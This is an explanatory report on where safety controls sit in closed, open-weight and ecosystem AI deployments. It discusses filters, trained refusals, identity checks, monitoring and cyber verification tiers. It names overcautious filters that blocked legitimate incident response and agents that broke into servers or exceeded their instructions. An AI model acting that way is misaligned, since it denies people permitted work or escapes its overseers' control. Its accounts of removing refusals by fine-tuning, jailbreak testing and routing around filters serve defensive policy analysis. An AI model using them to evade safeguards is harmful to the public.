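# Where safety controls can sit in closed, open-weight and ecosystem AI deployment

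## Closed models, open weights and the layers around them

An AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights, whose values are set by training. Anyone who has the file and powerful enough computers can run the model, copy it and change it. Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, keep the file on their own servers or those of contracted hosts and sell access to the model as a service. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download, as Alibaba does with most of its Qwen family and Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. Most people use either kind of model through an ecosystem deployment, a product in which one company runs the model, another provides the application and others provide the tools. The arrangement matters for safety because it determines who can screen users, block a request, correct a fault or withdraw the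 model.

### One request, from the user to a tool and back

Suppose a customer of an online bookshop types "Where is my parcel?" into the shop's help assistant. The bookshop runs the application, which is the chat window and the software behind it. Before passing the question to the model, that software puts a system prompt in front of it and adds a description of the available tools. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the shop wrote and the customer normally never sees, such as "answer only questions about orders" or "never promise a refund".

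The bundle goes to a hosted inference service, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access to them. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, which a language model does one token, or small piece of text, at a time. The service may belong to the model's developer or to another company, and the bundle may reach it through a broker. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that one such broker, OpenRouter, routes traffic from over five million developers across more than 300 models from more than 60 providers.

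The model cannot look up a parcel itself, so it outputs a formatted request for the tracking tool, with the order number filled in. The bookshop's application reads that request and calls the courier's tracking system. It then adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the inference service again. The model writes a sentence for the customer, and the application displays it. At least three organisations handled the customer's request, in addition to the developer that trained the model. If the weights are public and someone else hosts them, that developer may never learn about the exchange.

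The bookshop might also have trained the model further on its old help-desk conversations. This is called fine-tuning, and it changes the model's weights, whereas a system prompt only changes the text the model receives.

A control point is any place along this route where some party can observe, limit, change or stop what the model does. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) sorts the parts into a model stack (datasets, code, weights) and a larger system stack, which adds the system prompt, interface and usage logs above the model, and the chips, storage and drivers below it. The upper layer has become more important as models have started to use tools. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, argued in July 2026 that the software between people and models can affect performance more than changing the model does.

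### The same weights in several arrangements

"Closed" and "open-weight" describe whether the developer has released the model's weights, while "ecosystem" describes how many parties stand between the model and the user. An ecosystem deployment can therefore use either kind of model. If the bookshop builds on Claude, it has a closed model in an ecosystem deployment. A hospital that downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it on its own server for its own staff has an open-weight model and hardly any ecosystem.

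A model can also be deployed in several ways at once. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists test results for DeepSeek-V3.2 through both DeepSeek's own service and the hosting company Fireworks, and for GLM-4.7 through both Z.ai and another host, Together. Anyone can also download either model. If DeepSeek bans an abusive customer from its service, the customer can open an account with another host or run the weights on rented machines.

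Evaluators face the same complication. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) quotes the developers' advertised prices for two open-weight models, although AISI ran neither on the developer's own service. The same weights may also give different results on different services. *How far behind are open models*, from the makers of the WeirdML benchmark, warns that some third-party hosts may degrade a model's performance.

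A model can also start out closed and become open-weight later. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights while it finished safety work, as Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By mid-October 2026, Epoch AI was ranking it as the top open-weight model on cyber tasks.

### Release by degrees

Discussion of release in AI research used to focus on which code, models and findings a laboratory should publish. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that this question was too narrow, because a model is both information that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does work for them. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane calls this structured access and compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

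Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Use controls are fragile without this protection, so Shevlane favours models that run in the cloud, where the user has no copy to alter.

Shevlane uses a case from Microsoft to argue against relying on partial disclosure. Researchers there worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot. He argues that no amount of disclosure permits only the good uses, since people know either too little to run the software or enough to do anything with it. A developer also cannot take information back or stop its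 recipients from sharing it.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, presented the choice of how to release a system as a six-step scale, drawing on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Step, with an example | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed (DeepMind's Gopher) | Nothing, or an announcement and selected samples | Everything, though outsiders cannot check its claims |
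| Gradual or staged (GPT-2 in 2019) | Successive versions, or access for successive groups | Study misuse and stop before the next stage |
| Hosted (Midjourney) | A window for simple input and output | Filter, log, suspend accounts, withdraw the model |
| Cloud or API (GPT-3) | Queries from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning on the developer's servers | The same, and limit the rate of requests |
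| Downloadable (Stable Diffusion, once its weights were out) | The weights, to run, study and alter privately | Set licence terms, with little technical means of enforcing them |
| Fully open (BLOOM) | Weights, training data, code and documentation | Publish corrections that users may ignore |

An API, or application programming interface, is a connection through which one company's software sends requests to another's.

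Some steps toward openness give up more than others. A developer that moves from a hosted interface to an API loses some secrecy. Outsiders, for example, worked out the sizes of GPT-3 models by running tests through OpenAI's API. A developer that moves from an API to a download permanently loses the power to revoke access. Restricting downloads to approved people helps less than it might seem to, because any of them can share the file. Stability AI planned to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Staged release fits awkwardly on this scale because it is more a timetable for moving between levels of access than a level itself.

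Solaiman and Shevlane both address the objection that holding models back concentrates power in a few rich companies. Solaiman treats it as one of the main arguments for wider access. Shevlane replies that developers could hand access decisions to others, or governments could regulate them, and that researchers could examine a private model at arm's length. This reply works only if somebody builds the institutions to do these things, because keeping a model closed doesn't create them.

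### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Shevlane illustrates the difference between model-level and system-level safeguards with a developer that does not want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, so that the model never learns enough to diagnose, or train the model to refuse. Both are model-level safeguards because they are part of the weights. The developer could instead leave the model unchanged and use system-level safeguards, which operate around it, such as vetting users and turning away anyone who wants a diagnosis, or filtering out medical questions before they reach the model.

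If the developer publishes the weights, its vetting and filter stay on its own servers and don't apply to people who download the model. The trained refusals and the gaps in the model's knowledge are part of the weights, but anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for someone with the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite experiments in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid "unlearning", the attempt to remove knowledge after training. They find it more promising to keep harmful material out of the training data from the start. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, goes further than this evidence when he calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack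 oversight*.

System-level safeguards have the advantage that they can distinguish between users. A model with no medical knowledge is useless to a quack, but also to a nurse who wants a leaflet translated, whereas a developer who vets users can admit the nurse and refuse the quack. The developer can also tighten a filter the day someone finds a flaw in it.

A company that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model can still add its own moderation filter, which is why Basdevant and colleagues distinguish an open model from an open system. They argue that safety is better understood as a property of the system, because a model lacks the context to judge what a request is for. That seems right when the operator wants to run a safe product, but anyone with the weights can run the model without such safeguards.

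### The lag behind closed models, and the scale of use

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. For each day since 1 January, it compared the best open-weight model available with earlier leading models and found the most recent date on which the leader was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in 5% of resampled comparisons. If it must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. Even that may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. On cyber tasks alone, AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus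 4.6 from February on short exercises and Opus 4.5 from the previous November on simulated network attacks. That is a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's counterpart, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. AISI also cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest figure, dated 16 October 2026, of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. This figure comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. If lags of this size persist, a cyber capability that a closed developer now restricts with filters and account bans will be available in open-weight models without those controls in well under a year.

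Use is harder to measure, though every indicator suggests there is a lot of it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 942 million downloads of Qwen models and 476 million of Meta's Llama models by March 2026 from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a site where people upload and download weights). Downloads are a poor proxy for active use because automated software fetches the same small models repeatedly, while a firm that serves a model to millions may download it only once. By traffic, open-weight models handled nearly a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. By June 2026 the platform's five busiest models by token count were all open-weight, though Business Standard (2026) notes that open models did not lead in the number of requests. On another gateway, Vercel's, their share of tokens rose from 28.4% on 24 June to 62% on 22 August. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight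 Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* rightly warns against treating one gateway as the whole market. In science, 44.0% of the 2026 papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Companies are more hesitant about putting the models into products. In Mozilla's survey of over 950 developers, 79% used open models but only 51% had deployed one in production, compared with 63% for closed models.

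### What openness gives, and what it costs

Open weights have benefits that a closed service struggles to match. AISI notes that users can host models privately without sending data back to the provider, adapt them to special tasks, and keep a stable version that no supplier can alter or retire. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, needs the weights. Basdevant and colleagues add that openness lets regulators and independent researchers examine systems and keeps customers from depending on one vendor. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run, for attackers as well as legitimate users. One long run of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model made less progress.

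The main risk of open weights comes from the same permanence that makes them dependable. Nobody can switch off a copy of the model, whether a hospital or a criminal holds it. Once the weights are released, the developer can't monitor those copies, improve their safeguards or recall them. Some of the harm is already happening. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

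Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers is disputed. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely.

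The defenders' best case comes from Hugging Face. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers that month, its staff tried to investigate with closed Claude models, but the models' safeguards misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. The staff turned to open-weight models, including GLM-5.2. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, published by The Next Web, quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The episode shows a filter blocking a legitimate user who was responding to a break-in. But a closed developer could have met that need by giving verified investigators a less restricted service, so the episode is stronger evidence against blunt filters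 than for publishing the most capable weights.

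## Finding who can apply a control at each layer

It helps to list who takes part in the deployment before proposing a filter or an identity check. Nine roles cover most cases: data supplier, developer, modifier (anyone who changes the model after the developer trains it), model hub, hosted inference service, cloud or chip supplier, application developer, tool supplier (the courier, in the bookshop example) and user.

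One company may fill several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI is a research laboratory, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. The paper maps links among about 9,700 organisations, extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. It describes the result as a network rather than a chain, partly because the links include loops, such as user data going back to improve a model. The map is densest around the 36 model providers the research started from and omits private deals, so the bookshop still has to ask its own suppliers who hosts the model and whether a broker can send the same request to different hosts.

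With the parties listed, put five questions to each proposed control:

1. Who operates it?
2. What can the operator see: single messages, patterns across many accounts, or nothing at all?
3. Can the user switch it off?
4. Can the operator update it, and does the update reach everyone or only those who install it?
5. Can anyone revoke access to the model if the control fails?

The operator of a control need not be the company that made it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François et al., 2025) lists closed moderation services that can guard open models, such as Mistral's, and open tools that work with closed models.

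### Six controls under three arrangements

In the table's last column, an application developer such as the bookshop uses an open-weight model that another company hosts. If the shop instead bought a closed model from the company that developed it, that company would keep the controls it has in the first column, and the shop could add its own.

| Control | Closed model on the developer's service | Open weights on the user's own machine | Ecosystem deployment |
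|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Developer sees training data, not users. User can't undo it. An update means a new model, which reaches everyone. | Developer acts before release only. User can train or feed the knowledge back in. Updates reach those who download them. | Developer acts before release. A modifier or a search tool can bring the material back. Host chooses when to update. |
| Trained refusal | Developer builds it in. User can sometimes talk the model round. Updates reach everyone. | Developer built it in and sees no use. User can remove it. Updates are optional. | Developer or latest modifier shapes it. A modifier can weaken it, even by accident. Host chooses when to update. |
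| Input and output filter | Developer sees prompts and answers. User can't switch it off. Updates can take effect the same day. | User runs it, if anyone does, and can switch it off or ignore updates. | Host, application or both run it on the traffic they see. User can't switch it off but can go elsewhere. Each updates its own. |
| Identity check | Developer sees account details, can require the check and can tighten it. | A hub may check before download. Nobody checks whoever receives a copy. | Host checks the application company, which may check its customers. Each can tighten its own check. |
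| Usage monitoring | Developer sees patterns across accounts. User can't switch it off. Updates apply at once. | Only the user has logs, and can delete them. | Host and application each see part of the traffic and update their own monitoring. Developer sees none of it. |
| Tool permissions | Developer sets them for built-in tools, sees the calls and can change the rules. | User sets the agent's permissions. Tool supplier sees calls to its system and can refuse them. | Application and tool supplier each set limits, see the calls and can change the rules. |
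| Revoking access to the model | Developer can close an account or withdraw the model. | Nobody can. | Host or application can cut off its own customers. |

The filter, the identity check and usage monitoring change most between the first two columns. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the open-weight developer Z.ai, explains that all three require the developer to control the interface between the user and the model. Once the weights are public, responsibility for these controls passes to hubs, hosts and applications. A developer may still want to publish a filter alongside the weights, since even an optional one catches accidents, deters unsophisticated abusers and gives application developers something to build on.

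Few users need the skill to remove trained refusals themselves. A professional team can strip them once and upload the altered model, as Tse and colleagues note, and ordinary users can then download it. So "can the user switch it off?" should include using somebody else's altered copy. Closed models, in the first column, are also vulnerable because some developers sell fine-tuning on their own servers, which customers can use to override the model's refusals.

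Tool permissions remain more effective than other system-level safeguards when a model's weights are open. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing software Drupal, gives the example of a database command in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). A model can write the command, but whether it runs depends on the permissions of the software around the model and on what the computer, network and database allow. Someone with a local copy of a model can turn off every approval prompt on their own machine, but they still need an account to get into another company's system, such as a courier's. Permissions of this kind help only when the harm has to pass through someone else's system, so they don't stop a model from producing harmful text or images by itself.

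Licence terms are a weak candidate for the table because they do badly on the five questions. The rights holder usually can't see a violation, and when it learns of one, it can only threaten or sue. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited, as evidence that legal terms offer little practical security after release.

A filled-in cell also shows only that a party could apply a control. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues (2026) read the technical reports and model cards of widely downloaded open-weight models. For Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and LG's EXAONE-Deep, they found no mention of any of the safety techniques they looked for. The developers may have used some without saying so, but a company building on either model can't rely on undocumented safeguards.

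### What the Partnership on AI assigns to each party

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, ran an early version of this exercise. In April 2024 it held a workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub on who could reduce the risks of open models. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang published the results that July in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*. They map eight kinds of party, from compute and cloud providers to users, with evaluators working at several stages. They also describe 15 measures (ten to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond) and name the primary actors for each. Several measures have more than one primary actor, so the counts below add up to more than 15.

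| Party | Measures as a primary actor | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 12 | Filter training data, test for misuse, build durable safeguards, stage the release |
| Application developer | 6 | Add safeguards for the particular use, monitor users, penalise violations |
| Hub or hosting service | 5 | Moderate the models it carries, penalise violations, decide when to stop hosting a model |
| Modifier | 1 | Add safeguards for the particular use |

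The modifier is a secondary actor for seven more measures. That seems like little responsibility for a party that can undo the developer's work, though Srikumar and colleagues expected this layer to need closer attention as it matured.

The map is most useful for following a single harm. For sexual images of real people made without consent, the developer can screen the training data, and both the developer and the modifier can add content filters. A hosting service can remove models tailored to produce such images, an application can detect the images and let users report them, and a social network can limit their spread.

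The five questions show that some of the map's assignments are weak. The map lists developers among the primary actors for monitoring misuse and withdrawing a model. But Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that after an open release, a developer can do little more than read public forums and take in reports, and can't shut down systems that others have built on the weights. The map also puts hubs and hosted inference services in one category. A hosted service can monitor how people use a model, but a hub can't once they have downloaded it, so a deployer should list the two separately even when one company runs both.

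None of the 15 measures has a cloud supplier, data supplier, app store or user as a primary actor. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), covers some of these actors. Cloud suppliers can protect weights from theft, app stores can set terms of use and report misuse, and members of the public can report incidents.

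### Counting what a filter prevents

The table shows where a control can sit, but not how much harm it would prevent. Suppose people send an open-weight model 1,000 harmful requests a day, and a filter stops 95% of the harmful requests it checks, wherever it runs (these numbers are invented). The developer filters all the traffic on its own service, other hosts filter half of theirs, and nobody filters requests to local copies.

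| Route | Harmful requests | Requests the filter checks | Blocked | Succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service | 700 | 700 | 665 | 35 |
| Other hosts | 200 | 100 | 95 | 105 |
| Local copies | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 760 | 240 |

Putting the developer's existing filter on all host traffic prevents 95 more successes a day, whereas raising the filter on the developer's own service from 95% to 99% prevents only 28 more, even though that service carries most of the traffic. Extending the filter to hosts requires no better technology, only hosts willing to run it.

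Both figures assume that people give up when the filter blocks them. If half of the 760 blocked requests move to local copies and succeed there, the total number of successful requests rises from 240 to 620. The developer would still record blocking 95% of the harmful requests it received, but the filter would have prevented only 38% of harmful requests across all routes from succeeding.

If a share *d* of blocked requests moves elsewhere and succeeds, the number of successes is 240 + 760*d*, and each extra request that a filter blocks prevents 1 − *d* of a success. If *d* is one half, the better developer filter prevents 14 successes instead of 28, and the wider host filter prevents 47.5 instead of 95. The host filter prevents more unless a much larger share of its blocked requests moves elsewhere and succeeds. If that share is half for the developer's newly blocked requests, it would have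 to be about 85% for the hosts' for the two filters to prevent the same number. That is possible, because someone who deliberately picked an unfiltered host may be quick to find another.

Srikumar and colleagues thought it unclear how much users prefer cloud versions to local ones, given the hardware and expertise that local use requires. For the largest open-weight models, Tse and colleagues expect this risk to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because of the compute and skill needed to serve and fine-tune them. But an abuser without those resources can try another host instead of running a local copy. A closed model normally has no other copy to move to, so the abuser has to settle for an open-weight model, probably one some months behind. A control that pushes people onto a weaker model is still useful, especially when the newest capability is the dangerous one.

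Buytaert applies the same reasoning to governments. He argues that before blocking a release, they need clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than shift access to another country or distribution channel. A developer can apply a smaller version of this test to its own filter by asking where blocked requests are likely to go. It should also account for the information it loses when an abuser leaves a service that keeps logs.

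### Responsibility and control

Buytaert, who places himself "firmly in the open-weights camp", proposes that each party should be responsible for what it controls. Developers would be responsible for training, testing and the decision to release, and hubs for showing where a model came from and checking the files. Product builders would be responsible for permissions and human approval, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety in the United States, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers pass a test, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

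This is a good rule for assigning work before anything goes wrong. If an AI agent deletes an article from a website, the people who built the publishing system decided whether the agent had permission, whether anyone could reverse the deletion and whether the system recorded it. They had the control and could see what it was for.

Buytaert argues that a developer cannot shed its responsibility by publishing the weights and so giving up control, because the release is itself a decision the developer controls. This argument holds for dangers the developer could have found by testing beforehand. It is less clear what the developer owes when a stranger later modifies the model for harm, and Tse and colleagues treat this as an open question.

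The rule that responsibility follows control fails when the party able to act cannot see the harm. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias from system prompts, describes a case in which several companies along the chain can each add a system prompt but see only their own. Suppose the bookshop's assistant starts treating some customers worse than others. The fault might lie in the shop's prompt, in one that a supplier added earlier, or in the way the two combine. Each company can rewrite its own prompt, so the rule makes both responsible, but neither can tell whether a rewrite would help.

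Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call this limited view along the chain the "accountability horizon". Better documentation would extend that horizon, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the documents published with open weights concentrate on performance rather than safety. Companies may also keep what they know about risks confidential. *No One to Blame* (2026) observes that companies can benefit from the boundaries between them, because each boundary gives them a chance to blame another company in the chain.

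*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge and capacity to prevent harm, as well as its control. This is better than considering control alone, but counting knowledge gives parties a reason not to look for abuse. A host that keeps no logs, for example, might claim it isn't responsible for its customers' abuses because it didn't know about them. The test should therefore include what a party could have found out with reasonable effort.

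Whenever one party operates a control and another sees the harm, the map needs a channel between them, with a named person at each end. For example, a social network may see abusive images made by a model that a hub hosts. The hub can remove the model only after someone traces the images to it and tells the hub.

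## Controlling access to a closed model

Suppose someone asks a closed model to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for a web browser bug. The person may be a defender who needs to know how serious the bug is or a thief who wants to use it, and both could type the same words. The developer therefore puts several controls between the request and the answer, each using information that the others lack.

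### From sign-in to suspension

A developer may verify who owns the account that sends a request. When a defender and a thief send identically worded requests, an identity check is the control best placed to tell them apart. It also makes it harder for banned users to return under another name, but it gives no information about what a verified customer will ask for next.

The access tier uses the customer's identity to set which models the account can reach and how strict their filters are. It blocks requests that are fine from some users but not from others. For example, a verified tester might get help with a browser exploit but not with an attack on a power grid.

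An input filter, usually a smaller AI model called a classifier, then checks the request. It catches openly harmful requests and familiar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), even when the main model would have answered them. When a harmful request looks innocent, the filter has little evidence to identify it by.

If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it. A model can help with most of a long job and decline the harmful part, whereas many filters can only pass or block the whole request. But the model can't check what the user claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. A claim such as "I have permission to test this browser" should count for little unless something outside the conversation supports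 it.

Refusals trained into a model normally treat all users alike, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a refusal boundary that the company can adjust based on account data. For accounts it considers higher-risk, OpenAI switches on a stricter setting that refuses most dual-use cyber requests, meaning those that could serve either attack or defence.

The output filter checks the answer, so it can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking question. In higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. If the monitoring detects signs that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to release it.

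All of these controls can allow a request that is dangerous only in combination with others. OpenAI's threat model includes a user who spreads individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. Monitoring an account's history can expose patterns such as repeated attempts to chain several exploits together. An AI agent can also exceed its instructions, so a different monitor checks for harm that no user requested. It reads Astra's reasoning and actions as the agent works and can pause the conversation, but sometimes only after the first harmful action. This monitor doesn't cover every interface.

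A thief can rephrase a blocked request, but suspending the account ends the attempts, at least until the thief gets another account. OpenAI can also take milder steps, such as tightening an account's filters or inviting the user to apply for trusted access, which gives verified users capabilities withheld from the public.

### Fable and Mythos: one model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic offers the same weights under two names, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted customers. When a filter on Fable detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, normally answers instead. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), says that users are told whenever this happens. Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted.

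The September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, show how much capability the filters block. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of known crashes in an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed, and the model produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials. Fable 5.1 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because its filters fired consistently across the tests. Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Any enterprise customer can use Claude Security, so a company can benefit from the stronger model without permission to prompt it directly.

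Anthropic provides direct access for security work through its *Cyber Verification Program*, which it expanded to three tiers in October 2026. Every tier covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Who can apply | What Anthropic checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Photo ID for a person, or registration details for an organisation; the security work they do; multi-factor sign-in | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real |
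| Red Team Access | Organisations whose staff attack systems with permission (up to 75 users) | The organisation's identity; evidence of its testing work, such as an accreditation or a past report; secure devices; background checks on staff | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids or interbank transfers (up to 25 users) | The same security controls and more; authority to test those systems; a review in collaboration with the US government | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |

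Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target time for Specialized Access. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage remain prohibited in every tier, and approved users may still have some legitimate requests blocked.

### OpenAI's programme and the limits on Astra

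OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, also called Daybreak access. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals verify their identity, while organisations apply on behalf of their teams. Individuals must also turn on stronger account security to use the Daybreak Blue level. OpenAI makes an organisation's application answers part of the contract, so a false answer could count as a breach.

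The programme became more important with GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's rules, this rating means that Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out a plan to give the model's advanced cyber features first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue users. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model itself went first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers to follow within days.

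OpenAI measured what Daybreak Blue unlocks by giving Astra the same kinds of task with and without it. On tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real, Astra's completion rate rose from 2.4% without Daybreak Blue to 92% with it. On simulated attacks of the kind that authorised testers run, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary advanced cyber requests. The tier therefore opens some kinds of work much more than others, and defenders can do little exploit testing with Astra before they join.

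Both companies run similar schemes for biology. OpenAI limits its scheme to vetted organisations and reviews both the institution and the intended use. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biological safeguards on Mythos 5.1 but not its cyber safeguards, which the separate cyber scheme covers.

### What the latest tests found

The tests below measure different layers of protection, so their results are not directly comparable. The figures in brackets are for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

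| Test | What was switched on | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's biology test of Astra | Model and safeguards | 82.9% (66.2%) | 4.7% (1%) |
| OpenAI's own test of Astra on severe biology requests | Model only | 99.8% (94.3%) | 2.2% (1.1%) |
| OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test of Astra | Model only | 91.5% (59%) | Not measured |
| Anthropic's cyber test of Fable 5.1 | Filters | Reached the test's maximum | Fewer than Fable 5 at launch |

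SecureBio's result is the most useful because an outside organisation ran the test with the safeguards in place and measured both failures to refuse and wrongful refusals. SecureBio gave Astra some requests that it thought a model should refuse and others that were benign. Astra refused many more of the requests it was supposed to refuse than Sol did, but it also refused nearly five times as many benign ones. SecureBio counted both full blocks and vague non-answers as refusals.

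OpenAI's jailbreak test is less impressive than it looks. Other AI models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly. OpenAI guarded against one obvious problem by taking half of the prompts from an attacker model that it hadn't used in Astra's training. Anthropic's filter test has a different weakness, since the examples may be too easy for a system that reaches the maximum score.

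Data from ordinary use helps measure wrongful refusals. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in less than 5% of sessions, so at most that share could have involved a wrongful fallback. Anthropic admits that it set the filters conservatively to release the model sooner. Fable 5.1's filters make fewer such mistakes but still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. They let anyone search source code for flaws but block the same search in compiled programs, on the theory that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't.

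The developers also pay people to attack the whole system. A bug bounty on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that lets a user work as if the safeguards weren't there, in over 1,000 hours of testing. Four private organisations tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they got more feedback on its filters than ordinary users do. However, OpenAI's own searches found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, which OpenAI then took steps to fix. AISI also made progress toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief test.

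Testing on this scale takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated attacks on Astra took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip. That is about 23 years on a single chip. The estimate counts only the computing used by the model under attack. OpenAI also says that monitoring Astra's agents for unauthorised behaviour in daily operation carries a "significant compute cost".

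### Why most flags can be wrong

A filter can perform very well on such tests even if most of its flags are wrong. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful (these numbers are also invented). Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Requests | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 5 |
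| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

Only 95 of roughly 10,095 flags are right, or 0.94%. If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Because *p* is one in 100,000, even a small *f* makes most flags wrong. Raising the catch rate to 100% would add only five correct flags. For half of the flags to be right, the filter would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 105,000, about a hundredth of its current rate.

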